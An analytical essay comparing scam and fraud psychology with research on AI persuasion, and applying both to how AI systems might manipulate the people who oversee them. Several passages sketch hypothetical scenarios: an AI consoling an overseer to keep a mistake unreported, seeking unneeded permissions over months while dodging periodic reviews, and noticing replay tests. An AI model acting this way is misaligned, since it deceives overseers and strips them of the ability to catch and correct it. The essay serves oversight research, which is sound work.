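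Victims don't always accept good evidence at once, even from someone they trust. Shadi had already noticed that her supposedly rich partner claimed he couldn't afford a phone with a camera. He sent her one photograph a month. Her psychologist then investigated him and brought his real photograph, age, job and education to the next session. Shadi still struggled to accept it at first. Police officers, relatives and banks meet the same resistance from some victims of other frauds, even when they bring proof.

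Victims who accept a warning must immediately give up the relationship or the expected profit and admit they were fooled, often by someone they had defended to the person giving the warning. Rejecting the warning avoids all of this for the time being. A relative who says "I told you so" makes the warning harder to accept.

Scammers can also warn their targets about scams before anyone else does. Some scammers who contacted Spokoyny and colleagues' decoys complained about all the cryptocurrency scammers online and asked whether the decoy had met any. Someone who has already discussed scams with a sympathetic new friend may find it harder to believe that the friend is a scammer.

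### Calming victims, and robbing them again

In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Erving Goffman examined what happens after the loss. A target who has just lost his savings may go to the police or come after the swindlers. One of the swindlers, whom Goffman calls the *cooler*, therefore sometimes stays behind to console him, so that he accepts the loss and goes home quietly.

Goffman argues that the target needs consoling for more than the lost money. He went into the deal believing he was shrewd, and the result suggests he was an easy victim. The cooler has to give him another way to see himself, for example as a man who took a reasonable risk and had bad luck.

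Goffman then applies the idea to everyday disappointments such as losing a job or a lover. A company might have a respected person break the news, offer a lesser post, or let an employee resign instead of firing him. Each method softens the blow to the person's view of himself and makes him less likely to cause trouble. Goffman argues from theory and illustrations, and doesn't measure how often cooling works. But the essay offers a good explanation of why some victims go quiet, which is that silence lets them keep a better opinion of themselves.

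An online fraudster can simply stop replying, so cooling is less necessary. Criminals can also exploit victims who remain angry and short of money through a *recovery scam*, in which someone offers to get the lost money back for a fee. After Simon tried to report his loss to the local police and the FBI, another scammer offered to connect him with the Secret Service for more money. Fifteen of the 26 people Oak and Shafiq interviewed paid again in follow-up scams, run by scammers who offered to recover their losses or impersonated someone else.

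Past losses make a recovery fee look small. A fee of $8,000 to recover $800,000 seems worth paying if the chance of success is just over 1%. But of the 58 victims whom the Associated Press and FRONTLINE interviewed, only one got any money back, and it came from her bank. A recovery scam also lets victims see themselves as fighting back instead of only as victims. The authorities often don't offer them that role. The police had told Simon to accept that his money was gone.

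An AI system could calm an overseer who realises they should not have approved something. It might apologise, say that anyone would have made the same decision and propose a small correction that nobody else needs to review. The overseer would feel better and have less reason to report what happened. No research shows AI systems doing this to real overseers. An honest system might also apologise and suggest a correction, so the warning sign would be a proposal that keeps the mistake between the two of them.

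### Overseers have different reasons to stay

The intervals in long frauds suggest that a check limited to one conversation or one week will often miss the deception. In the hospital example, the engineer refused one request and approved another five months later. A reviewer who read one week chosen at random would have about a 1 in 21 chance of picking the last week, and even then would see only a change labelled as routine tidying. To recognise the deception, the reviewer would also need to see the refusal from the first week.

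Review periods based on how long fraud takes could also be too long for AI systems. In Spokoyny and colleagues' conversations, payment details typically appeared after about 75 messages, which would take about 13 days at the conversations' average pace. An overseer who exchanges 15 messages a day with an AI system would reach 75 in one working week. Reviewers might therefore do better to count messages than days, although a system could also wait for months, since it loses little by waiting.

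A Ponzi scheme is eventually exposed because it owes more money every month until it can't pay. Nothing similar forces the discovery of an unnecessary permission, which could remain in place for years if the AI system doesn't use it in a way that anyone notices.

Some of the reasons fraud victims stay should be weaker for overseers. Overseers haven't lost their own savings, so they have no money to win back. They usually aren't in love with the system, and they wouldn't lose a partner or a planned marriage by ending contact with it. An overseer may still like a system that is pleasant and makes work easier, and people are slower to suspect someone they like. This attachment is much milder than the one Mahi described, but it may be enough to stop an overseer from asking an awkward question.

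A similar hope of recovery could also arise with AI systems. If an approved change causes a fault, the system can say that one more permission would fix it. The overseer must then choose between granting the permission and reporting a fault caused by a change they approved.

Inconsistencies may be even easier to explain away at work than in a romance. Honest AI systems make mistakes, give muddled explanations and change their plans, so an overseer can find an innocent reason for almost anything.

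Reputation is probably the main reason victims stay. If the hospital engineer becomes suspicious in the sixth month, she can't raise the problem without revealing that she renewed a temporary password six times and approved the final change in under a minute. Each earlier approval gives her another reason to decide that the system is trustworthy, because if it isn't, she was careless. This resembles the sunk cost effect, except that she has invested her professional judgement rather than money.

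Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, describes a similar problem in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. An employee who suspects that a job interview was a sham can't report it without revealing that they were looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal doesn't claim that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, and says that until they do, they should expect late and incomplete reports. An organisation could easily make the same promise to the people who oversee its AI systems. This would remove their fear of punishment but not their embarrassment, so someone who didn't make the original approvals should also review them.

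Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which took about $18 billion from some 50,000 people, suggests that professional overseers can ignore warnings even when they aren't in love or hoping for a profit. The analyst Harry Markopolos gave the SEC an eight-page document in May 2000 with a list of warning signs and a mathematical proof of fraud. According to *Ponzi Schemes*, a page by the fraud examiners' association ACFE, he submitted evidence again in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008, without success. The scheme ended when the stock market fell, investors rushed to withdraw their money and Madoff turned himself in. The SEC's staff might have failed to act because they were overworked, didn't follow the mathematics or were reluctant to revisit earlier decisions. Any of these problems could also affect people who oversee AI systems.

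## What experiments show about manipulation by AI systems

Researchers have apparently never tested an AI system that spends months trying to mislead people whose job is to oversee it. They have tested parts of this, such as a week of friendly texting, repeated advice from the same adviser, and a short conversation that ends in a decision about money. In most of these experiments they told the model to persuade or deceive people, so the results are good evidence of what a model can do when instructed but weaker evidence of what it would do unasked.

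### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed insiders of scam compounds, also tested whether a language model could win someone's trust over several days. They enrolled 32 volunteers, most with ties to a university, in what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days and spent at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was a language model.

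Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scam manuals and victims' chats, though they kept the conversation platonic. To make the model seem human, software delayed its replies by a few minutes, broke long messages into short ones, added typing errors, went offline at night and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's fake trading platform.

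Ten volunteers withdrew, leaving 22. They trusted the model more than the human partner (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, 46% (about ten people) installed the app that the model recommended, and 18% (about four) installed the one that the human recommended.

The result on trust is the stronger of the two because every volunteer rated both partners, which controls for some people being more trusting than others. But the model scored clearly higher only on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The difference in reliability could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.076). An overseer probably trusts an AI system because its work is sound, not because it is a good listener, so the clearest finding is about the kind of trust that matters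 less for oversight.

The app result is less certain. Ten people installed the app the model recommended and four installed the human's, but whether that gap exceeds chance depends on how many installed both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 3% on a standard test. If nobody installed both, it is about 18%. The gap may also reflect the apps themselves, because the human partner recommended a puzzle game and the model recommended a productivity tool, each with its own pretext, and people at a university may have had more use for the tool. Swapping the apps for half the volunteers would have shown whether the choice of app mattered.

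In this experiment, the model outperformed novices. The human partners had six hours of training over two days and did the texting as part of their ordinary jobs, whereas compound workers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The ten withdrawals matter less for this comparison, since anyone who left stopped chatting with both partners at once. They probably inflate both installation rates, because people who found the chats dull had more reason to leave. If none of the ten would have installed anything, the rates fall to 31% and 13%.

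Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, with GPT-4o in support, and both are now several generations old. A current model would probably do at least as well if it followed the same instructions, but it is less certain that it would follow them. One sentence in the instructions was enough to make Claude 3.7 Sonnet pose as a person, and when Gressel and colleagues asked three models of that period 300 times whether they were AI, none of the answers disclosed it. Developers may have made newer models harder to use in this way.

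Some volunteers had doubts. The model forgot one person's name and introduced itself twice to another, but an apology for being "so forgetful today" was enough to allay suspicion. Another volunteer asked their partner directly about using AI and believed his reply that he was typing between work projects. Yet once the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The question had also become much easier, because the volunteers now knew there was a model to find and had only two candidates. Overseers already know they are dealing with an AI system, so it would gain nothing from a false identity. But they could still accept a reasonable excuse for each slip and then forget it, as the volunteers did during the week.

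### Instructions to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, separates the effect of talking to a persuasive model from the effect of telling it to manipulate. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro.

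Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, gave their opinion again and then made two decisions. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their choice. In the health experiments, they compared two invented food supplements and could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply. In the policy experiments, they considered a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies, and could sign a petition or donate to a charity. Participants didn't know that the petition and the charity were invented.

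The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. A second group talked to a model with the same hidden goal but with instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The third group had no AI and turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The shares below come from the counts in the paper.

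| Decision | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards, no AI | Did the model beat the cards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: stake the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | Yes, in both groups |
| Finance: ask to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% | Not reliably |
| Policy: sign the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | Yes, in both groups |
| Policy: donate | 15% | 15% | 12% | Not reliably |
| Health: pay for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% | No |
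| Health: ask to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% | No |

The model changed behaviour in finance and, for the petition only, in policy. Instructing it to manipulate made no reliable difference to any of the six decisions, but did affect some beliefs. In the health experiments, 55% of people who started out against the supplement the model promoted came to favour it when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% when it was given only the goal. They still didn't buy more of it. In fraud, too, people's beliefs and actions often differ.

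An AI judge that read the policy conversations found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other model. The first model used these tactics more than three times as often but got almost the same number of signatures. People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt with people who were already resisting. The judge was also unreliable in difficult cases, agreeing with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of borderline ones.

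The finance result also needs careful interpretation because participants staked the bonus on their own final strategy. A conversation that left them feeling better informed could have raised the figure without any manipulation. The model had a harder task in the health experiments because the cards imitated customer reviews and worked unusually well. Participants in those experiments also found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because its safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

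Results from one country were a poor guide to results in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a reliable difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves in the health and policy experiments, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. An organisation that tests a system on overseers in London can't assume the findings hold for its team in Bangalore.

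### Why models persuade

A model can be persuasive in conversation even when it avoids obvious manipulation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written in their place. After this practice, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

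This lead came from the volume of text the models produced. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made a model write at human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12, and that number predicted persuasion well whether or not the claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

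An overseer who reads a long, detailed justification may likewise be swayed by its length. An organisation could limit how much a system writes in support of a request. This defence would be unusually easy to implement, but it would also cut useful explanation, and nobody has tested whether it improves real approval decisions.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. This fading gives an organisation only limited protection, because an approval takes effect at once and an overseer returns to the same system the next morning, before the influence has had much time to wear off.

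The same group also measured behaviour. In one experiment with a £1 bonus, a model raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers, although the canvassers had to make their case by text. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions in conversations of about seven minutes. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with people who had chatted to a model about something neutral. These effects are larger than those Akbulut and colleagues found, at least partly because that study compared models with a set of one-sided cards, which are more persuasive than a neutral chat.

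The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue worked well on attitudes but increased signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Escalating commitments increased it by 20.6 points, and a mixture of all the strategies by 23.7. With only eight strategies and fairly similar results, a modest link between attitude and action could easily have gone unnoticed. But the effects also occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had been unsympathetic, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already agreed. The engineer in the hospital example resembles the second group because she already wants the fault fixed, so a system would only need to get her to act.

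### Advice from a system with a good record

In most of these conversations, the two parties had not dealt with each other before. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied what happens when people deal with the same adviser repeatedly, and one of their experiments comes close to a convincer. American students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was allowed to lie, and could change their answers after each discussion.

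For the first four questions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and there the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

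| Model's advice on the first four questions | Student learned the correct answers | Student did not learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who never learned the answers couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. Those who did learn them became much warier of the bad adviser. But learning the answers also seems to have made the good adviser more dangerous, because two-thirds of the students accepted an incorrect answer from it that they had been almost certain was wrong.

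The rise from 38% to 67% deserves some caution, because Jones and colleagues planned their tests to compare advisers, not to measure this difference. In two earlier experiments, which used questions students were unsure about, the helpful adviser succeeded about equally often with feedback (95%) and without it (90%). Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI adviser mostly starts high and falls when people see mistakes. If so, avoiding being caught giving bad advice matters more to a system's success than using a convincer.

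Checking an AI system's work is usually good advice, and the students who could check were far better at resisting an adviser that was always wrong. But checking protects much less against a system that does honest work until the request that matters. The hospital engineer checked the repairs and they worked, a case that belongs in the top left cell of the table.

Students were much more likely to switch when they could discuss the model's answer. Across all conditions in the same experiment, 42% of these students switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line hint giving the answer. In a further experiment, advice from a model persuaded people 83% of the time, and advice from another person 65%. However, the students had little at stake, and the average conversation in the first experiment lasted just over a minute. A professional who is accountable for the result would presumably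 take longer and give in less often.

### Manipulation without instructions

If an AI system came to pursue an aim of its own, nobody would have told it to manipulate anyone. The closest case in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues is a model that was given a hidden goal and forbidden to deceive, but still used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies. They also ran simulated conversations in which a second model played the participant. There, the first model used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its replies when it only had to help the participant decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. Simulated participants drew out more manipulation than real ones did, so these percentages are too high, but their order suggests that a goal is enough to produce some manipulation.

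Training can have a similar effect without any stated goal. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out the simulated users who rewarded harmful advice. Evidence from ordinary use is harder to get. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between Anthropic's Claude and members of the public, all from one week in December 2025. They used AI classifiers to find conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways they might regret.

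Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of the three kinds of harm occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development. The software figure is the better guide to an overseer's work, and it is reassuring. But for privacy reasons the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a drift like the one in the hospital.

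Claude misled people far more often by agreeing with what they already believed than by making things up. Users then built on that agreement and sought more of it. In some of the worst cases, Claude kept agreeing, across 30 to 50 exchanges, that a user was the victim of an organised conspiracy. Mirroring and reassurance also play a large part in romance scams, but the purpose differs, since nothing suggests that Claude's replies were aimed at getting anything from these users. Users rated these conversations more positively than average, so developers who train models on such ratings risk rewarding the behaviour.

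People may come to depend on an agreeable model within weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that after three weeks with a sycophantic model, people were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Most people given a choice of AI styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. In another trial, described in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, on personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

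The two trials don't really contradict each other, since one varied how much the model flattered people and the other varied what they talked about. Neither trial dealt with work. An overseer needs less comfort from a system than someone who confides in it, but could still come to prefer a system that always agrees with their assessments.

### Experiments on people who check AI

Very few studies involve overseers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the research as a mixture of theory and controlled tests with mostly artificial checking tasks, and says that empirical work has only begun to explore how people oversee AI in real settings. One exception is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Langer and Baum, 2026), which followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. However, it studied the quality of the tutors'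 working lives, and the assistant was not trying to mislead anyone.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing resistance to error. Machine-learning researchers look for mistakes in an AI-written paper whose text the experimenters have deliberately corrupted. One group can question AI "audit agents" about the paper and the work behind it, while another must search the code without AI tools. This tests whether people can find faults in a finished document, but a manipulative system would also answer their questions, offer excuses and repeat its requests over time. Jones and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Benton and colleagues in which models sabotaged business decisions. That experiment is closer to an overseer's situation, but it did not follow anyone for months either.

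A long experiment on overseers would be easier to justify than one that put volunteers' savings at risk. An employer could tell its overseers that some requests over the coming year will be tests, get their consent, and have a model work towards getting them to grant a permission that has no real effect. Knowing about the tests would make the overseers more careful, so the results would probably understate the danger, but they would still be better evidence than a one-minute quiz or a week of text conversations about hobbies.

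### How an AI system differs from a fraudster

Until someone runs that experiment, an organisation has to judge how far the evidence on fraud applies to manipulation by AI systems. An AI system differs from a fraudster in several ways, some of which help the defender.

A person who suspects a scammer can block the number, but an overseer can't just drop an AI system. The system has a legitimate role, the fault it proposes to fix may be real, and ignoring it holds up other people's work. Knowing that the system is a machine doesn't make up for losing this protection. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But unlike a bank trying to protect a customer from a romance scammer, the organisation owns the channel, so it can decide how long a request may be, when it may arrive and who else sees it.

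A single model may deal with every overseer in an organisation. Whether this helps the system or the overseers depends largely on what the system can remember. If 40 overseers each handle 25 requests a day, a system with access to all the outcomes could learn from 1,000 decisions daily and quickly find which explanations work on whom. A worker in a scam compound handles dozens of conversations at most. The system loses much of that advantage if the organisation keeps each overseer's history separate and doesn't use approvals as training data. The overseers are then in the better position, because 40 colleagues can compare what the system told them, while fraud victims rarely know one another. Discovering one manipulative exchange would also cast doubt on every other copy of the model, whereas arresting one scammer leaves the rest at work.

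Complete records are probably the defender's greatest advantage. Unlike most fraud researchers, an organisation can keep every word exchanged between an AI system and the people who use it. It can also replay a conversation, which is impossible with a human con artist. It could return the system to the third month of the hospital case, change one detail, such as whether the engineer seems hurried, and see whether the system's explanation changes. If the system produced a manipulative reply in only 2% of independent replays, 200 replays would have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of producing at least one. This works only if the system behaves in a replay as it did in the original conversation, and a capable system might detect that it is being replayed. The organisation also has to recognise the manipulative reply, and existing content filters missed the friendly stages of simulated romance-baiting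 scams.

A person manipulated by an AI system may give an approval instead of a payment. Approvals are easier to undo. The organisation can withdraw a permission in seconds, while fraud victims seldom get their money back. It can also make an approval provisional or let it expire after a week. But withdrawing a permission doesn't help if the system has already used it to copy data or change something else. The overseer also gives up nothing at the time of approval. Someone about to send £90,000 has at least one strong reason to hesitate, and their bank balance later shows that the money has gone. An overseer approving a routine change has no such reason to hesitate and no such reminder afterwards.

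Not knowing an AI system's motive mostly makes manipulation harder to resist. A fraudster wants money, so consumer agencies can give people a simple rule, such as never to invest through someone they have met only online. No such rule fits an AI system, because its legitimate work often involves asking for access. The system may have made an honest mistake, learned to tell people what they like to hear, followed an outsider's instructions, or pursued an aim that nobody gave it. Some defences help whatever the motive, such as requiring a second approver, which protects against both error and deceit.

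How people respond to wrong advice from an AI system depends on whether they think it made a mistake or deceived them, and they seem to be poor at telling the two apart. Jones and colleagues asked students about an AI adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The students rated "made errors" at 5.7 out of 7 and "intentionally instructed" to mislead at 5.9. The model had instructions to mislead them and could have answered the questions correctly. An overseer who takes deception for a mistake will correct the one request, perhaps report a fault, and keep working with the system.

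## Whether training protects people

An organisation that wants its overseers to resist manipulation will probably start by training them. Training is cheap, and banks, police forces and employers already rely on it against fraud. In experiments, a few minutes of teaching can make people much better at rejecting scams on the same day. Most of that benefit fades within weeks or months, and studies of bank customers and hospital staff have found little or no effect on everyday behaviour.

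### How forewarning is supposed to work

Forewarning means teaching people about a deception before they meet it so that they resist it. Researchers also call it *inoculation* because its best-known theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s, compares persuasion to infection. McGuire argued that exposure to a weakened argument against a belief could protect that belief, just as exposure to a weakened germ in a vaccine protects the body. In his experiments, people met a mild attack on a belief they had never thought to question, such as the value of brushing their teeth, and then read or wrote a rebuttal. They later resisted a stronger attack better than people who had only read arguments in favour of the belief.

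On this theory, the mild attack shows people that someone could change their minds, which gives them a reason to prepare, and it gives them practice in answering back.

Training people to resist fraud is hard partly because most people think it happens to others. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) cites a survey of 2,000 adults in which 83% said that other people were more likely to be scammed than they were. Some of them may be right, since repeat victims raise the average risk. But the belief gives people a reason to ignore warnings, and telling them that they are at risk does little to change it. The FTC review cites a study that tested four kinds of health warning and found that none made people less optimistic about their own chances. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* reports that confidence tended to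 be high even after a fraud.

Training seems to work better when it shows people that they can be fooled. The Stanford Center on Longevity summarises experiments in which people had to see their own vulnerability, for instance by falling for a harmless example, before they could resist illegitimate persuasion. Training for people who oversee AI systems could begin with a few sample requests that fool most of the participants.

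In most experiments on forewarning, participants know that a persuasive message is coming and can prepare their answers. Nobody knows when a scammer will call, so the warning has to come to mind during the deception. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, tested whether it does. In what looked like an unrelated questionnaire, they gave some participants a made-up warning that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that con artists exploit this. Everyone then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Half read it carefully, while the others had to do sums at the same time.

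Participants rated how manipulative the advertisement seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The warning raised the average rating from 4.2 to 5.0 among careful readers, but made almost no difference among those doing sums (4.4 without the warning and 4.5 with it). Afterwards, 96% of the people who had received the warning could pick it out of a list, so the distracted readers still remembered it but made less use of it when judging the advertisement. Scammers distract people with fear or affection, but an overseer working through a long queue of requests is in much the same position as the people doing sums.

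Warnings can also backfire. Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, describe how a warning can make people more vigilant or easier to persuade, depending on the context, who delivers the warning, and how.

### Lessons and how quickly they fade

In 2003 AARP, an organisation for older Americans, ran one of the first trials that followed a warning with a staged scam. Volunteers telephoned people listed on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. According to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024), the volunteers reached 119 people and either warned them about telephone fraud or asked about television programmes. Within five days, someone called again with a fraudulent sales pitch, and those who had been warned were significantly less susceptible to it.

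Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested the idea again with 895 known fraud victims and a longer wait. Volunteers warned some of them about the scam they would later meet, warned others about a different scam, and asked the rest about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called to say that they qualified for a government grant and that a company would help them apply for a $279 fee. The caller asked them to accept a package with information and an invoice.

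The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* reports that warning people about either the same scam or a different one reduced the number who accepted without hesitation. After four weeks, only the warning about a different scam still worked, possibly because people forget the details of a particular scam but remember the general message that callers lie. But the warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, while the warning about a different scam produced more people who voiced doubts and accepted anyway. An overseer who doubts a request but still approves it has gained little from the training. The difference after four weeks was also surprising and comes from a single experiment, so it is weak evidence for preferring general warnings.

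Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, provide the clearest evidence of how a lesson's effect fades. They randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson covered five tactics: promises of huge returns, claims of expertise, claims that many similar people have already invested, urgency, and small gifts that create a sense of obligation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a genuine one. Three months later, half of those who had taken the lesson received it again in the other format. Everyone still in the study took another test after six months.

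| Average willingness to invest | No lesson | Text only | Video only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, same day | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Not yet given |
| Genuine offer, same day | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | Not yet given |
| Fraudulent offers, six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

On the first day, the lesson reduced interest in the fraudulent offers by more than two points and interest in the genuine one by much less. Six months later, people who had taken a single lesson were no warier than people who had taken no lesson. Those who had received the reminder were still about half a point less interested in the fraudulent offers than the untaught group, roughly a quarter of the original effect.

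Two reviews describe this result differently. The FTC review says that after six months, people who had received the information were no better at telling real offers from fraudulent ones. Jensen and colleagues say that the effect lasted at least six months if people got a reminder after three months. In the paper, a single lesson had no detectable effect at six months, while a lesson followed by a reminder had a small one. The six months run from the first lesson, so the study shows only that some benefit lasts three months after a reminder.

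The study also doesn't show whether the reminder strengthened the first lesson. People in the reminder group had last studied the material three months before the final test, and the others six months before, so a single lesson at month three might have worked just as well. The practical advice for employers is still to repeat the training, but the results don't show that the effects of repeated lessons build up.

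The benefits of interactive practice also fade. *What does trust have to do with it?* (DeLiema, Robb and Wendel, 2024) compared interactive training with written tips and two control groups. In the interactive version, people judged real and fake emails and websites, and after each one they saw the clues to whether it was genuine. The final test had ten items, half of them fake, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*. Both kinds of training helped people recognise scams and genuine messages, and the interactive version worked better. Two to three weeks later, the improvement in spotting scams had shrunk.

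In other trials, protection faded at a similar rate or faster. In a small trial described in the FTC review, people who had read a leaflet about fake technical support were no better at avoiding a staged scam call two weeks later. In another trial, the benefits of a security course had gone within a month. On this evidence, a yearly course, which many employers offer, would leave overseers with little protection for most of the year.

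### Better judgement or just more suspicion

Someone who rejects every message will catch every scam, so a trial that tests people only on scams can't show whether training improved their judgement or just made them more suspicious. Researchers also need to include genuine messages and count the *false positives*, meaning genuine messages that people mistake for scams.

In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) tested whether brief advice helped 1,000 people in Kenya tell scams from genuine text messages. Each person classified six messages, and half of them then spent about a minute reading common advice, such as to watch for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN, before everyone classified six more. In the second set, people who hadn't read the advice correctly identified 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. Those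 who had read it and were not paid for correct answers scored 8 percentage points higher on scams but 9 points lower on genuine messages. Paying people for correct answers made no reliable difference.

A standard measure from the psychology of perception, called *d′* (d-prime), separates the two explanations. Suppose that each message looks more or less suspicious, and that people flag whatever exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more scams but also flags more honest messages. Improving judgement means that scams and honest messages look more different from each other. The measure is

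*d′* = *z*(share of scams flagged) − *z*(share of genuine messages flagged),

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the Kenyan averages this gives

- without the advice: *z*(69%) − *z*(29%) = 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05
- with the advice: *z*(77%) − *z*(38%) = 0.74 + 0.31 = 1.04.

Judgement did not improve at all. People only lowered their threshold, and they also became more confident in their answers.

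Part of the problem was that two of the four genuine messages contained features the advice warned about, and people who had read the advice were more likely to reject those two. Kubilay and colleagues recommend that banks stop sending messages that look like scams. Similarly, an organisation that warns overseers about sudden deadlines and requests sent by direct message should forbid its own AI systems to use either. Overseers would then wrongly suspect fewer honest requests, and a request that broke the rule would deserve attention.

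In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) found the same shift with emails. Younger and older adults either read about the typical features of scams, learned them interactively or had no training. The training made people more cautious but no better at telling scams from genuine emails.

In other experiments, training did improve judgement. Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, compared four kinds of training, from general tips to practice based on inoculation theory. The practice made Americans significantly better at detecting fraud without making them less trusting of genuine messages. A later study by DeLiema and colleagues had similar results. Both studies used real as well as fake messages, and feedback on the real ones may stop people from rejecting everything. *Spot the Scam* also included an interactive version but found only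 more caution, so practice evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement.

### Results outside the laboratory

Volunteers in an experiment know they are being studied, and often know that some of what they see is fake. To find out whether training works without that hint, researchers have to follow people in their daily lives.

In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a warning through its online banking site, aimed at clients over 40. The bank told them to hang up on anyone who asked for the code to their national digital login, whoever the caller claimed to be. Jensen and colleagues compared 247 clients who were defrauded in the six months before or after the message with a sample of 1,200 other clients. Few clients under 40 had received the warning, so the researchers could test whether fraud against older clients fell relative to fraud against younger ones. They found no effect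 in any of their statistical models.

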